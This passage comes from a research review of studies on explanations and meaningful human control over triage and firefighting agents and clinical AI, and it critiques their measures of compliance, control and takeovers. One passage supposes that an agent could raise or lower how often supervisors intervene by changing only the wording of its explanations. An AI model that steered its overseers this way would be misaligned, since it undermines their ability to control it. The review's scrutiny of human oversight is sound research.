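Measuring normative control required someone to judge which decisions complied with the guidelines. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience went through 64 patient cards in three hours and judged whether each of intensive care, the ward and home treatment was acceptable for each patient. A participant's score was the share of their decisions that the nurse had marked as compliant. This standard is attractive because it is public, so a hospital can state it in advance and expect doctors to know it.

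The score can, however, penalise good judgement. The nurse considered the patients one at a time, without knowing how many beds were free. If a patient is severely ill but fairly fit, the guidelines prescribe intensive care. A participant who sends that patient to the ward, to keep the last bed for someone who may need it more, is counted as violating the guidelines, even though they exist to do good for as many people as possible. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants reasoned this way, but could not check this with their design. There were also too few beds for anyone to comply every time, and participants complied in only 54% of decisions overall. The researchers call compliance a weak measure because an agent might also follow the guidelines by coincidence, with nobody in control of it. Guidelines help least when patients are tied, and where they do settle the matter,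 they may differ between countries, as the Dutch and German rules on age did.

Moral control is measured against the participant's own standard, so it doesn't require a shared one. Before working with the agents, participants said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count when beds were scarce, and which patients they should favour. The researchers then scored each decision against these answers. If a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, sending them to the ward scored 0 and treating them at home scored −1.

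The average was close to zero in every condition. Van den Bosch and colleagues think that their abstract questions did not make people reflect deeply enough to reveal what they really valued. That may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the average was still −0.14 when the agent decided alone using a formula that included the participant's stated preferences, whether or not she really held them. The scoring seems to be at fault. A married patient with mild symptoms may need no bed, but sending that patient home counts against the participant's values. A better test would keep the patients the same, reverse the stated preferences and see which decisions changed. It would also be closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which concerns how a system would behave if people's reasons were different.

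Even a perfect score for moral control would not show that the decisions were good. A participant who thought men should come before women would score well if the team favoured men. The measure also treats the values that people state beforehand as fixed. If an explanation of the consequences persuades a doctor that age should not count after all, her decisions will no longer match her earlier answers and her score will fall, even though she deliberated as the designers hoped.

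Researchers could instead tell several experts how many beds are free and ask them to judge each decision. Van den Bosch and colleagues say that more experts and more context would have improved their study. A panel can reveal one nurse's idiosyncrasies, and the amount of disagreement shows how contested each case is. If nine experts out of ten would send a patient to intensive care, a doctor who sends him home should at least have an unusual reason. If the experts split six to four, treating the majority as correct means marking four experienced colleagues as wrong. Researchers could measure the two rates of reliance again if they left out the split cases, but those are the cases that made the task morally contested.

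Verhagen and colleagues used a kind of consensus to decide when a person rather than a robot should make a decision. In a survey, 54 people rated how morally sensitive firefighting situations were, from 0 to 6, and how comfortable they would be if the robot decided. On average, respondents became uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2, so the researchers used that as the threshold. One of their robots left decisions to people only when the sensitivity was above 5.0, so participants were supposed to take back decisions rated between 4.2 and 5.0. Taking back one rated 4.0 counted as an inefficient intervention, even if the participant had noticed a moral problem that the formula missed. The researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth about when people should decide. Their threshold is better than an arbitrary one, but it measures how comfortable people are with robots making decisions,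 and they can be comfortable even when the arrangement is bad.

The remaining substitute for a right answer is the quality of the reasoning. Researchers could check whether a doctor got the facts right, considered the case for both patients and could say why she rejected one of them. Two doctors who choose different patients could both do well on this measure. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisers that may match their decisions, their value-based reasoning, or both, since personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. But agreeing with an adviser's reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning is good. The paper cites earlier work in which people looked less critically at an AI's reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion.

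Reasoning is also difficult to score, because an experienced nurse may recognise what matters at once and say very little, while a novice lists every consideration she can think of. A doctor who has just read in an AI's explanation that the older patient may die on the ward can repeat this to the experimenter without giving it any weight. To test whether she has weighed it, researchers could change the facts, for example by making the ward safer, and see whether her decision or her confidence changes. They would still have to judge whether any change was for a good reason, and people who disagree about who should get the bed may disagree about that too.

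### Turning five measures into one

Verhagen and colleagues combined five of their measures into a single score for meaningful human control: the control questionnaire, the quiz about the situation, the quiz about the agent, the share of correct interventions and the responsibility ratings. They converted each to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the lowest as the score. They call this the cascade approach because they take the minimum in several steps, but the result is the same as taking the minimum of all five at once.

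Suppose a participant scores 0.70 for experienced control, 0.55 for knowledge of the situation, 0.40 for understanding the agent, 0.90 for interventions and 0.80 for responsibility. Her overall score under the minimum rule is the lowest of these, 0.40, whereas the mean would be 0.67.

Averaging the five measures lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. If an expert's intervention score rose from 0.90 to 1.00, her mean would rise from 0.67 to 0.69, even if she understood the agent no better. That is hard to accept if control requires understanding, because feeling responsible for an agent does not make up for being unable to predict it. The mean also gives all five measures equal importance unless researchers choose other weights, which they would have to defend.

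Using the minimum assumes that every component is necessary and that nothing can compensate for the weakest. This fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that tracking and tracing are both necessary for control, but it is a stronger claim, because a person could need some understanding of the agent without her control being exactly as great as her understanding.

Using the minimum also requires that a score of 0.40 mean the same level of control on all five scales, which is doubtful. On a multiple-choice quiz with four options, a participant who knows nothing will score about 0.25 by guessing. On a five-point questionnaire converted in the usual way, someone who answers "neutral" throughout will score 0.50. A hard quiz will also be the lowest of the five scores more often than an easy one, even if participants have the same control. Chance affects the minimum too, because each participant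 answered only eight questions about the agent per task. One lucky guess could raise her quiz score by 0.125, and her control score by as much if the quiz was her weakest measure.

The choice of rule can decide whether an explanation appears to work. If an explanation raised the participant's knowledge of the situation from 0.55 to 0.75, her mean would rise from 0.67 to 0.71, but her minimum would stay at 0.40, her score for understanding the agent. Verhagen and colleagues partly deal with this by reporting which measure was lowest. Understanding of the agent was lowest most often (39%), which may mean that participants understood the agents poorly or that the questions about them were the hardest.

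## Do experts use explanations when they must decide fast?

In the triage study, the seven professionals mostly did not use the explanations, although all of them later called them useful. They may not have had time to read them, or they may have trusted the agents too much to look.

### The triage study

Four of the seven professionals had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. In the simulation, patients kept arriving at an emergency unit, and the professional had to send each one to intensive care, to the general ward or home. The professional could see each patient's age, profession, marital status, symptoms and general fitness. Patients got sicker as they waited, so if a professional stopped to read an explanation, other patients' conditions worsened.

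Each professional first dealt with 16 patients alone, then with a new set of 16 with each of the three agents. The agents always came in the same order: the one that gave advice, the one that divided the patients between itself and the professional, and the one that decided alone. The professionals used guidelines based on the real Dutch ones, and the experimenter told them to follow their own values where the guidelines gave no answer. One professional missed the round with divided patients because of a technical problem.

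The participants found the simulation fairly realistic. They rated it about 76 out of 100 both for how well it matched their own idea of triage and for how realistic its stresses were. Two of them thought the patients arrived too fast, and a slower pace might have left more time for reading.

### What the agents' rule did to patients

The dividing agent and the autonomous agent both used the point system described earlier. Symptoms gave up to 3 points, each stated preference added or subtracted 0.25, and a total of 2.5 or more meant intensive care. If the professional had answered "no priority" to a question, the fact in that question did not affect the score.

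The table shows how this affects patients with severe or average symptoms. In each row, the professional gave no priority on the remaining questions.

| Symptoms | Stated preferences | Score | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Two against the patient | 3 − 0.50 = 2.50 | Intensive care |
| Severe | Three against the patient | 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 | General ward |
| Average | One in the patient's favour | 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 | General ward |
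| Average | Two in the patient's favour | 2 + 0.50 = 2.50 | Intensive care |

Suppose a professional favours people under 60, women and people with children. A childless man of 64 with severe symptoms scores 2.25 and goes to the ward, while a mother of 40 with average symptoms scores 2.75 and goes to intensive care. The professional's three answers together outweigh a whole grade of symptoms, though she may have thought she was only saying how to break ties, the role the Dutch proposal of June 2020 gave to age. The score does not include the patient's fitness, which the professional can see on the screen.

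A feature attribution for the man would list his age, gender and family situation as reasons to send him to the ward, and his severe symptoms as a reason against it. She could learn from this that her own preferences had overridden his symptoms, which is probably the most important thing to know about the decision. She would not learn how close the decision was. If she withdrew any one of the three preferences, he would score 2.5 and go to intensive care. She also would not learn that a less ill patient had overtaken him, because the list covers one patient at a time.

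The advising agent followed the choices of the ten lay people, not this rule. The lay people had assigned care as if there were no shortage of beds, so their choices did not reflect any judgement about who should get the last one. The professionals believed that the advice reflected what doctors decide. Reading the feature attributions would not have corrected this belief, because they listed the five facts that the lay people had mentioned most but not who those people were.

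### What the professionals did with the explanations

The professionals felt confirmed when the advising agent agreed with them, and many changed their decision when it disagreed. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read", and another ignored the explanations because the agent represented other doctors. The professionals did use the survival chances that this agent displayed for each kind of care, and said these figures helped them cope with the time pressure. In the next round, five of them missed having these figures. They had seen the figures as an explanation of the agent's reasoning, although the researchers had not presented them as one.

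Although the patients were divided between the agent and the professional, most of the professionals felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because its decisions filled beds they might need. Two said reviewing the explanations took too long, and they left patients with the agent without reading why it had kept them. One deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would get care sooner.

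All seven professionals disliked working with the autonomous agent, often because they could not overrule it. Five said they read its explanations, but one of the other two said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." All seven felt they learned more from watching the agent than from reading its explanations.

There is little evidence that disagreement was the usual reason for asking for an explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues give figures on this only for the autonomous round, where two of the five readers asked only when they disagreed and the other three were simply curious.

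The praise in the interviews afterwards is also not fully reliable. Everyone said that explanations were useful, but their ratings of the advising agent's explanations averaged 3.38 out of 5, not far above neutral. After two hours with a researcher, people may be polite about what the researcher has built.

The professionals also rated how responsible they felt for the patients' well-being, averaging 4.58 out of 5 with the advising agent and 4.16 when the agent took some of the patients. Only six people took part in the latter round, so the drop amounts to two or three rating points in total across all six. The researchers give no average for the autonomous agent, but in the interviews the professionals felt least responsible for its decisions. All three agents offered explanations, so these differences are better evidence for the effect of who made the decisions than for the effect of explanations.

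### What seven people can show

Seven participants are enough to show that professionals may ignore explanations, but too few to estimate how often they do. The fixed order of the rounds is also a problem, because most participants had worked through three rounds, or 48 patients, before they reached the autonomous agent. They may have been tired or bored by then, which could partly explain why they felt so little responsibility in the last round.

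The evidence on whether the professionals read the explanations is also self-reported. Van der Waa and colleagues report no record of how often anyone opened an explanation or how long they looked at it. Thinking aloud may have made the professionals less likely to read, because it is hard to talk about one patient while reading about another.

The agents followed simple rules, and some professionals said they understood the autonomous agent's reasoning. People who have just answered four questions about their preferences may be able to guess why an agent built on those answers sends a patient to the ward. A more complex agent would give them more reason to read an explanation, but the explanation might also take longer to read. The main limitation is that nobody used the same agent both with and without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations changed any decision.

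### The follow-up with lay people

Van den Bosch and colleagues ran their larger version in February 2021. The 21 lay participants were well educated and aged 19 to 47. They first did triage alone, then worked with the three agents in random order so that order would not bias comparisons between the agents. They had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients.

The table compares each agent with working alone. "No difference" means that the researchers found no statistically significant one.

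| Agent | Moral load | Felt control | Decisions that followed the guidelines | Surviving patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave advice | No difference | No difference | More | More |
| Divided the patients | No difference | No difference | More, and the most of all | More |
| Decided alone | Lower | No difference | No difference | No difference |

People felt less moral load (the effort of applying moral principles) in the round where the agent decided for them, but they also liked that round least. They reported about the same sense of control in every round, even when they could not change any decisions, so it is doubtful that these ratings measured control, the first of the three components the researchers wanted to capture.

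Teams that divided the patients followed the guidelines best, although the agent alone did no better than a lay person alone. Part of the improvement over working alone may come from practice, since everyone did the solo round first.

The follow-up provides very little evidence about explanations. Van den Bosch and colleagues varied who made the decisions, not whether the agent explained them, and did not measure whether participants read anything. They recommend explanations as a way to connect people with a highly autonomous agent, but did not test this. Lay participants are also a poor guide to how a nurse would read an explanation, because they would not notice odd medical reasoning.

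The scoring rule had also changed. Patients now needed at least 3 points for intensive care. The agent averaged the participant's preferences with the patient's fitness to get a number between −1 and +1, then added it to the symptom score. A severely ill patient therefore no longer qualified for intensive care if this number was below zero. In the researchers' example, two patients have moderate symptoms and low fitness, and the participant prefers patients who are older, female, married and in a caring profession. A single 28-year-old male librarian scores 1.2 and is sent home, while a married 62-year-old nurse scores 2.6 and is sent to the ward. The difference is due only to their social characteristics, and a participant who read a good explanation of the librarian's case might well have been alarmed.

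### Too busy or too trusting?

Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the professionals saw no need to read the explanations because they trusted the agents too much. If they are right, explanations that are supposed to correct excessive trust will go unread by the people who trust too much.

The professional who skipped the explanations because "other doctors" stood behind the advice fits this hypothesis well, but lack of time would also explain most of what happened. Five of the seven read explanations in the autonomous round, the only round in which they had no patients of their own. They also disliked the autonomous agent, so unease may have made them look more closely. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give some professionals plenty of time and see whether they still ignored the explanations.

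Time pressure can make experts rely more on an AI even when the explanations don't change. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first and with an AI's estimate two weeks later, each time with a time limit on half of the images. They relied more on the AI under the time limit. In about 7% of the estimates made with AI, wrong advice led an expert to change an answer that had been right. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. The task was high-stakes but not morally contested, and the experiment did not vary explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations would have helped.

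It also matters whether people see the advice before or after they have made up their own minds. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI for ambulance crews, summarises research in which people relied more on an AI when they had little time to look at the case before seeing its advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses two experiments with lay people. Rastogi and colleagues showed the AI's prediction at the start, and people with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation after people had decided, and people with more time were more willing to accept it. In both experiments, people in a hurry tended to stay with whichever came first, the AI's answer or their own. Many of the triage professionals instead gave up their first opinion when the agent disagreed, which gives some support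 to the idea that they trusted the agent too much.

Experts can use an AI under time pressure if they can take in its output quickly. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 emergency clinicians limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some of the 12 simulated cases, a display summarised the important patient information as the case unfolded. In others, it also gave a recommendation at the end. Clinicians made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no AI, and they took no longer. Their accuracy with the summary alone did not differ significantly from their accuracy in either of those conditions. These cases had right answers, unlike the choice between two tied patients, but the result fits the triage professionals' preference for survival figures over paragraphs of text.

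When experts do examine an AI's reasoning, it takes time. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics, senior clinicians spent the extra time checking and criticising the AI. A hospital that wants this checking has to schedule time for it.

### The same advice with and without an explanation

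Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, compared explainable and non-explainable AI support, which the Dutch triage studies had not done. At the Medical University of Vienna, 32 physicians reviewed the records of 59 real, critically ill patients. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an AI's estimate and made a second estimate. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care, knowing that the pandemic had made beds scarce.

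The physicians believed that they were working with two AI systems. In fact both gave the same preset estimate, but one also showed a graphic of the factors that had supposedly influenced it most. The researchers measured how far the physicians moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

If a physician first estimates 60%, the AI estimates 40% and the physician then changes her estimate to 54%, the weight is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely.

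Physicians gave the AI's advice a median weight of 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, which was not a statistically significant difference. In February 2023, at least seven months after the sessions, the researchers asked the physicians how much they trusted each system. Those who remembered the systems gave the one with explanations a median of 7 out of 10 and the other a median of 4. So the explanations seem to have increased the trust physicians reported later without giving the advice more influence at the time.

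The physicians had four hours and typically finished in three, so they could have spent another minute on each patient. This weakens Laxar and colleagues' suggestion that time pressure may have left them too little time to question the advice. The researchers' other suggestion, that some physicians doubted what the graphic showed, is more convincing. The graphic mixed real factors with invented ones and its values were random, so the physicians had good reason to doubt it. A faithful explanation might have had more influence. Worryingly, physicians remembered the system with the partly invented explanation as the more trustworthy one.

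The physicians typically moved a third of the way towards the software's estimates, even though they rated their overall trust in it at only 4 out of 10 at the end of the session. This also complicates the idea that people follow an agent because they trust it too much. The weight on advice measures how much the software changed the physicians' forecasts of survival, a question that has a right answer even if nobody knows it yet. The morally difficult part was deciding who should get intensive care, and the researchers did not compare those decisions with and without explanations.

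### When control takes effect later

A professional who instructs an autonomous agent has to wait to see what her instructions lead to. None of the seven professionals felt that answering the questions about their values had given them control, even when they noticed that the agent was following their answers. For this situation, van der Waa and colleagues proposed consequence explanations, which could include simulations of what the agent would do.

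Zhang (2022) tested this idea in a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*. The supervisors included Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, who later ran the experiment with firefighting robots. Zhang first consulted a part-time firefighter, who ranked five kinds of explanation and favoured a combination of consequence and counterfactual explanations. The firefighter also thought that a team leader needed explanations more during a rescue than after it.

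Thirty-four people, recruited on campus and through personal contacts, supervised a robot that rescued disaster victims. They first ranked five grounds for rescuing one victim before another, including age, gender and how badly the victim was hurt. The robot followed this ranking, and they could not overrule its choices. It told half of them which victim it would rescue next and why, and which one it would have chosen under a different ranking. This was a narrow consequence explanation, because it predicted the robot's next choice but not what might happen to the victim who had to wait.

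People who received explanations knew more about the situation. They correctly answered an average of 40% of the questions about what would happen next, compared with 26% for people without explanations. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because one question was whom the robot would rescue next, and the explanation included the answer. Explanations did not increase people's sense of control, which averaged 3.10 out of 5 with them and 3.12 without.

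Time pressure may be part of the reason. Zhang had sped up the robot because the task was too easy in a pilot study, and four participants said they sometimes missed information. But six complained that they had too little to do, and one pointed out that they could only watch the robot and not change its choice. An explanation seems unlikely to make people feel in control if they can't act on it.

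This kind of explanation might be more useful for giving better instructions next time. About three quarters of the participants who received explanations thought they would use them this way to good effect, but Zhang could not check whether they were right because participants set their priorities only once.

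## Do explanations lead people to take decisions back from the agent?

Zhang's participants could not overrule their robot, so they had little use for its explanations. In a later experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, people who supervised a firefighting robot could press a button to take any decision back from it or hand any decision to it. This let the researchers count how often people took decisions back after reading different explanations.

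The 72 participants were lay people, most of them aged 25 to 34 and most with a master's degree. Each supervised two robots in turn, one of which kept more decisions for itself. Each robot searched a building with 14 offices for victims and fires, and the participant had at most 15 minutes before the building collapsed. Four kinds of decision came up: whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire, whether to put out a fire or evacuate people first, whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured victim.

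These decisions are less contested than the choice between two tied patients. Firefighting guidelines settle many of them, and the quiz during the task included questions with one correct answer about what to do in a given situation. The moral difficulty is greatest when a rescue would endanger firefighters. Even then, the simulated firefighters turned back whenever conditions were too dangerous, so a bad decision could waste a rescue attempt but did not kill any of them.

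### How the robot scored a situation

The robot predicted a moral sensitivity score from 0 to 6 for each situation and handed the decision to the participant if the score was above a threshold. Expert firefighters from Rotterdam had told the researchers which facts mattered most for each kind of decision. The 54 survey respondents rated situations and described what changes in the facts would have changed their ratings. Verhagen and colleagues fitted a formula for each kind of decision to the resulting 1,153 data points.

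The formula for rescuing a critically injured victim is:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes of resistance to collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold − 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

Suppose the building can stand for another 40 minutes, the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source. Neither of the last two deductions applies, so the sensitivity is 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47. The less autonomous robot had a threshold of 3.5 and would hand this decision over. The more autonomous one had a threshold of 5.0 and would keep it. If only the time changes, so does the allocation:

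| Minutes before collapse | Sensitivity | Robot with threshold 3.5 | Robot with threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 3.22 | Keeps the decision | Keeps the decision |
| 40 | 4.47 | Hands it over | Keeps the decision |
| 25 | 5.22 | Hands it over | Hands it over |

The evidence for the effect of time is weaker than the formula makes it look. Both versions of the survey's rescue situation gave the building 30 minutes, so the estimate must come from what respondents said would change their ratings.

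The formulas also show that moral sensitivity, as the respondents understood it, differs from how much is at stake. When the decision is whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, one victim in the building adds 3.76 to the sensitivity score but several victims add only 3.26. A robot that used this formula would therefore be more likely to keep the decision for itself with several victims than with one. A temperature above the safety threshold also gives a lower score than one close to it. Perhaps respondents thought extreme heat made the answer obvious, since the guidelines say firefighters should stay out in that case.

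### What the explanations changed

All participants saw a description of the situation, the two options, the predicted sensitivity and who was to decide. A third saw nothing more. Another third also saw a feature attribution, which showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the sensitivity score. The rest saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options, which the researchers had written by hand before the study.

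People who read about consequences accepted the robot's allocations less often. Verhagen and colleagues ranked all 144 acceptance rates, two for each participant, from lowest to highest, and the average rank was 59 with consequences, 78 with feature attributions and 80 with no additional information. Both differences from the consequence group were statistically significant. People in the consequence group took back more decisions than expected, which explains their lower acceptance.

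The overall association between explanation type and what people did with the robot's allocations was weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1). This analysis also treated each decision as independent, although the reported figures imply about 1,900 decisions, or some 26 per person, and someone who takes one decision back is probably more likely to take back the next. The comparison of ranks is better evidence because it uses one rate per person per robot.

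With the more autonomous robot, the difference was greatest in sensitive situations. Above a sensitivity score of 4.1, people who read about consequences took decisions back more often as sensitivity rose, while the other two groups showed no such trend. If this pattern is real, the explanations made people selective, which is much better than making them take everything back. But Verhagen and colleagues saw the pattern in a graph and report no statistical test of it. Some bars represent only 12 decisions, so a single takeover could raise a bar by 8 percentage points.

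The explanations had no detectable effect on capacity trust or moral trust. They also did not significantly change how much people said they agreed with the robot's allocations, even though people who read about consequences overruled the robot more. The explanations had no significant effect on the overall score for meaningful human control, which is a participant's lowest score on five measures.

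One possible reason is that explanations of consequences helped with one part of control and hurt another. The score for interventions was the lowest of the five in only 4% of cases with these explanations, compared with 10% with feature attributions and 16% without additional information. But the score for feeling in control was the lowest in 24% of cases with explanations of consequences, compared with about 17% with each alternative. People who take on more decisions have more to keep track of. Verhagen and colleagues recommend more training for this, though they did not test whether it helps.

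The robot's threshold mattered more than its explanations. The less autonomous robot gave 71% of decisions to the participant, and the more autonomous one gave 19%. People accepted the less autonomous robot's allocations more often, had more moral trust in it and had slightly higher control scores with it (51% on average, compared with 47%). With the more autonomous robot, people took back on average only 27% of the decisions it kept that had a sensitivity of 4.2 or more, the point at which survey respondents became uncomfortable with a robot deciding. This share varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A fire service that wants people to make the sensitive decisions would do better to have the robot hand them over than to rely on explanations to prompt people to step in.

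Only 38 participants (53%) noticed that one of the two robots they supervised was making most of the decisions, which is worrying for human supervision. Of these 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement, but the 22 are less than a third of all participants.

### Does taking a decision back show moral responsibility?

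Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people take on greater moral responsibility when an agent explains potential consequences. They argue that such explanations remind people of their duty to make things turn out well and give them some of the knowledge they need to be responsible. A person who doesn't know that a rescue may trap two firefighters can hardly take that risk into account. This interpretation also fits the graph, since responsible supervisors would step in mainly when a situation is sensitive.

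The interviews, in which 22 participants explained why they had acted as they did, provide some support. Five of the consequence group's reasons for taking a decision back concerned human control and responsibility, compared with none in the group without additional information. However, the feature attribution group gave four such reasons, and its takeovers did not increase significantly. So thinking about responsibility does not seem to explain why the consequence group differed.

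One participant who had read about consequences said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions." This rule refers to the sensitivity score, which all three groups saw. Someone could apply it by looking at the number without reading about the consequences, even though the remark sounds like it comes from a sense of responsibility.

Verhagen and colleagues do not report whether participants' responsibility ratings differed between the explanation groups, so the claim about responsibility rests on takeovers and a few interviews.

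Alarm could produce the same takeovers. A text that mentions deaths or injuries may make people uneasy about leaving a decision to a machine, even if they haven't weighed the options. In the graph, people who read about consequences took back more decisions at most levels of sensitivity, including some low ones, which fits general unease. The rise above 4.1 fits it less well, unless the texts were also more frightening in sensitive situations. Alarm may be appropriate, since a person who feels nothing on reading that a victim may die has probably not understood the situation. But if alarm causes the takeovers, an agent could get people to intervene more or less often by changing only its wording.

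People may also take decisions back because they want something to do, as some of Zhang's participants might have done if they could. Or they may guess that researchers who show them a list of dangers next to a takeover button expect them to press it. Neither motive alone would explain why consequences had more effect than feature attributions, but the list of dangers might strengthen both.

The comparison between the two explanations is not entirely fair, because they explain different things. A feature attribution explains why the robot scored the situation at 4.47 and therefore who gets to decide, but it helps little in deciding whether to attempt the rescue. The consequences of the rescue are useful information for that choice, but they are not a faithful account of what the robot did, because it allocated the decision using only its formula and threshold.

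The researchers who wrote the explanations also knew what could happen in the simulation because they had programmed it. Falling iron sometimes blocked the exit if the robot put out a fire first, and the fire sometimes spread if the robot evacuated people first. A real robot would have to predict such events in a building it had never seen, and it might leave out the worst outcome or list too many to read in time. The experiment therefore tested the effects of good consequence explanations, but not whether an agent can produce them.

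Knowing what people decided after taking over, and why, would help show whether they acted out of responsibility. Verhagen and colleagues report who made each decision, but not whether participants chose differently from the robot. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how many victims the teams rescued, though most participants rescued everyone, which left little room for improvement. Researchers could also keep the facts the same and vary how vividly the text describes them. If vivid wording alone led to more takeovers, alarm would be a more likely cause than responsibility.

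### What a takeover can measure

The idea of judging supervisors by their takeovers comes from *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024). It is based on signal detection theory, which classifies responses by whether there was something to detect. If the robot keeps a decision that a person should make, taking it back is a hit and leaving it with the robot is a miss. Taking back a decision that the robot could properly have made is a false alarm.

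Suppose a robot keeps 20 decisions, 5 of which a person should make. One supervisor takes back 4 of those 5 and 2 of the other 15. Her hit rate, the share of the 5 that she took back, is 80%, and 67% of her takeovers were necessary. A second supervisor takes back all 20. His hit rate is 100%, but only 25% of his takeovers were necessary, and he may not have read any explanations.

Verhagen and colleagues discussed these measures with five researchers who had published on meaningful human control. Two of them thought misses mattered for control and false alarms did not, because a person who intervenes unnecessarily still keeps responsibility. By that standard, the second supervisor does better. But the robot is supposed to spare the supervisor work, and someone who makes every decision may be too busy to make the difficult ones well. All five researchers also agreed that a miss caused by overload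 shows a lack of control, even though the supervisor has the authority to step in.

Their views on takeovers and outcomes were more cautious than the later conclusion about responsibility. One suggested that outcomes might be indirect evidence of control, and all five thought it important to know why a supervisor had not noticed that a situation was sensitive. The reason also matters when an intervention succeeds, because a supervisor may take a decision back by reflex, without considering the risks.

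The 2024 paper also required that a robot's explanations raise the supervisor's moral awareness without biasing her decisions. The firefighting experiment provides some evidence that explanations raise awareness but did not test whether they bias decisions. A list that described the victim's likely death in detail and mentioned the danger to firefighters only briefly could raise awareness and also push people towards a rescue.

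### Other explanations in similar simulations

Three bachelor's theses at TU Delft, supervised by members of the same research group, tried other explanations in similar firefighting simulations. Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, gave 20 people feature attributions and gave another 20 people general statements about how the robot allocates decisions. Trust and satisfaction were high in both groups and did not differ significantly between them.

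Some of the general statements were not very informative. When the robot handed over a rescue decision, it might explain that sensitivity exceeds the threshold in 30.77% of cases with a large distance and a high temperature. This implies that the robot would usually have kept such a decision. The statement left out the building's resistance to collapse, which was the only other fact in the formula and therefore the one that had made this case an exception.

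In *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time influence human supervision and trust*, Ibanez (2024) tested explanations that became less detailed as people gained experience. Ibanez studied 40 university students and found no significant difference from explanations that stayed the same. In *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots*, Negrilă (2024) studied explanations that people could request. On the study's poster, Negrilă reports high trust and few disagreements with the robot, and suggests that visual explanations may have overloaded people with information.

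These studies were too small to rule out modest effects, but their results are consistent with the larger experiment, in which feature attributions also made no significant difference to takeovers. Changing how a robot explains its allocations seems to matter less than telling people what may happen to the victims and firefighters.

### What firefighters said

Professional firefighters helped to design the robot's scoring but did not take part in the experiment. They may respond differently from lay people to a list of consequences. A lay person may learn from it that a rescue could trap the rescuers, but an experienced firefighter already knows this and may find the list a waste of time. But firefighters may take back more decisions than lay people whatever the explanation if, like the triage professionals, they want to decide as much as possible themselves.

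Verhagen asked firefighters what they wanted from a more autonomous robot for mapping buildings and finding victims. They most wanted it to navigate by itself, because steering it by camera through smoke is difficult. They cared less about object recognition, which they could do themselves. They also wanted active control and visual explanations to support their decisions. The resulting robot proposed three destinations, showed the reasons for them on a chart, and drove to the one the operator chose.

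Four lay people tried a small version of this robot, and two of them said they hardly used the chart. One firefighting expert, experienced in steering such robots by remote control, watched videos of the new system and of ordinary remote control. He thought the new system would reduce the operator's workload, but he wanted to be able to take full manual control and warned against making the system too complicated. He also wanted operators to "make enough decisions themselves, since we bring a lot of expertise."

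The 26 lay people who watched the same videos came to the opposite conclusion: they thought the new system would be harder work and less usable, and they preferred remote control. This disagreement is a reason not to assume that firefighters would react to consequence explanations as the 72 lay participants did, although it involves only one expert and a choice of route rather than a decision about whether to risk someone's life.

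In his dissertation, Verhagen concludes that "responsible human-agent teamwork requires agents to explain potential consequences of decisions." The experiment does not support "requires", since it found only a small increase in takeovers among lay people and no significant improvement in overall control. Elsewhere he is more careful and calls for studies with domain experts in realistic settings.

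The comments of the expert, a firefighter, suggest what such a study might find. He said that on some missions it might be better to leave victims for the moment and map the whole building first. A lay person who had just read that a victim might die would probably find this hard to accept. The firefighter was thinking of the mission as a whole, and a list of consequences for a single rescue might leave out people nobody had found yet.

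## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

The firefighting experiment showed that explanations can change how often people overrule an agent, but it could not show how often they were right to do so. Clinical experiments can usually show this, because most use diagnoses and other questions with known answers. Their participants are practising clinicians. The tasks are high-stakes but not morally contested, so the results apply most directly to the factual parts of a decision like the one about the last bed.

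If an AI is usually right, an explanation that makes clinicians more receptive to its advice, good or bad, can raise their accuracy. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not show that clinicians can tell good advice from bad.

### Language models that cite sources or show their reasoning

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system called CORA and tested it with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. CORA searches medical texts, has a language model answer a question from what it finds, and displays the passages the model cites. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and answered again.

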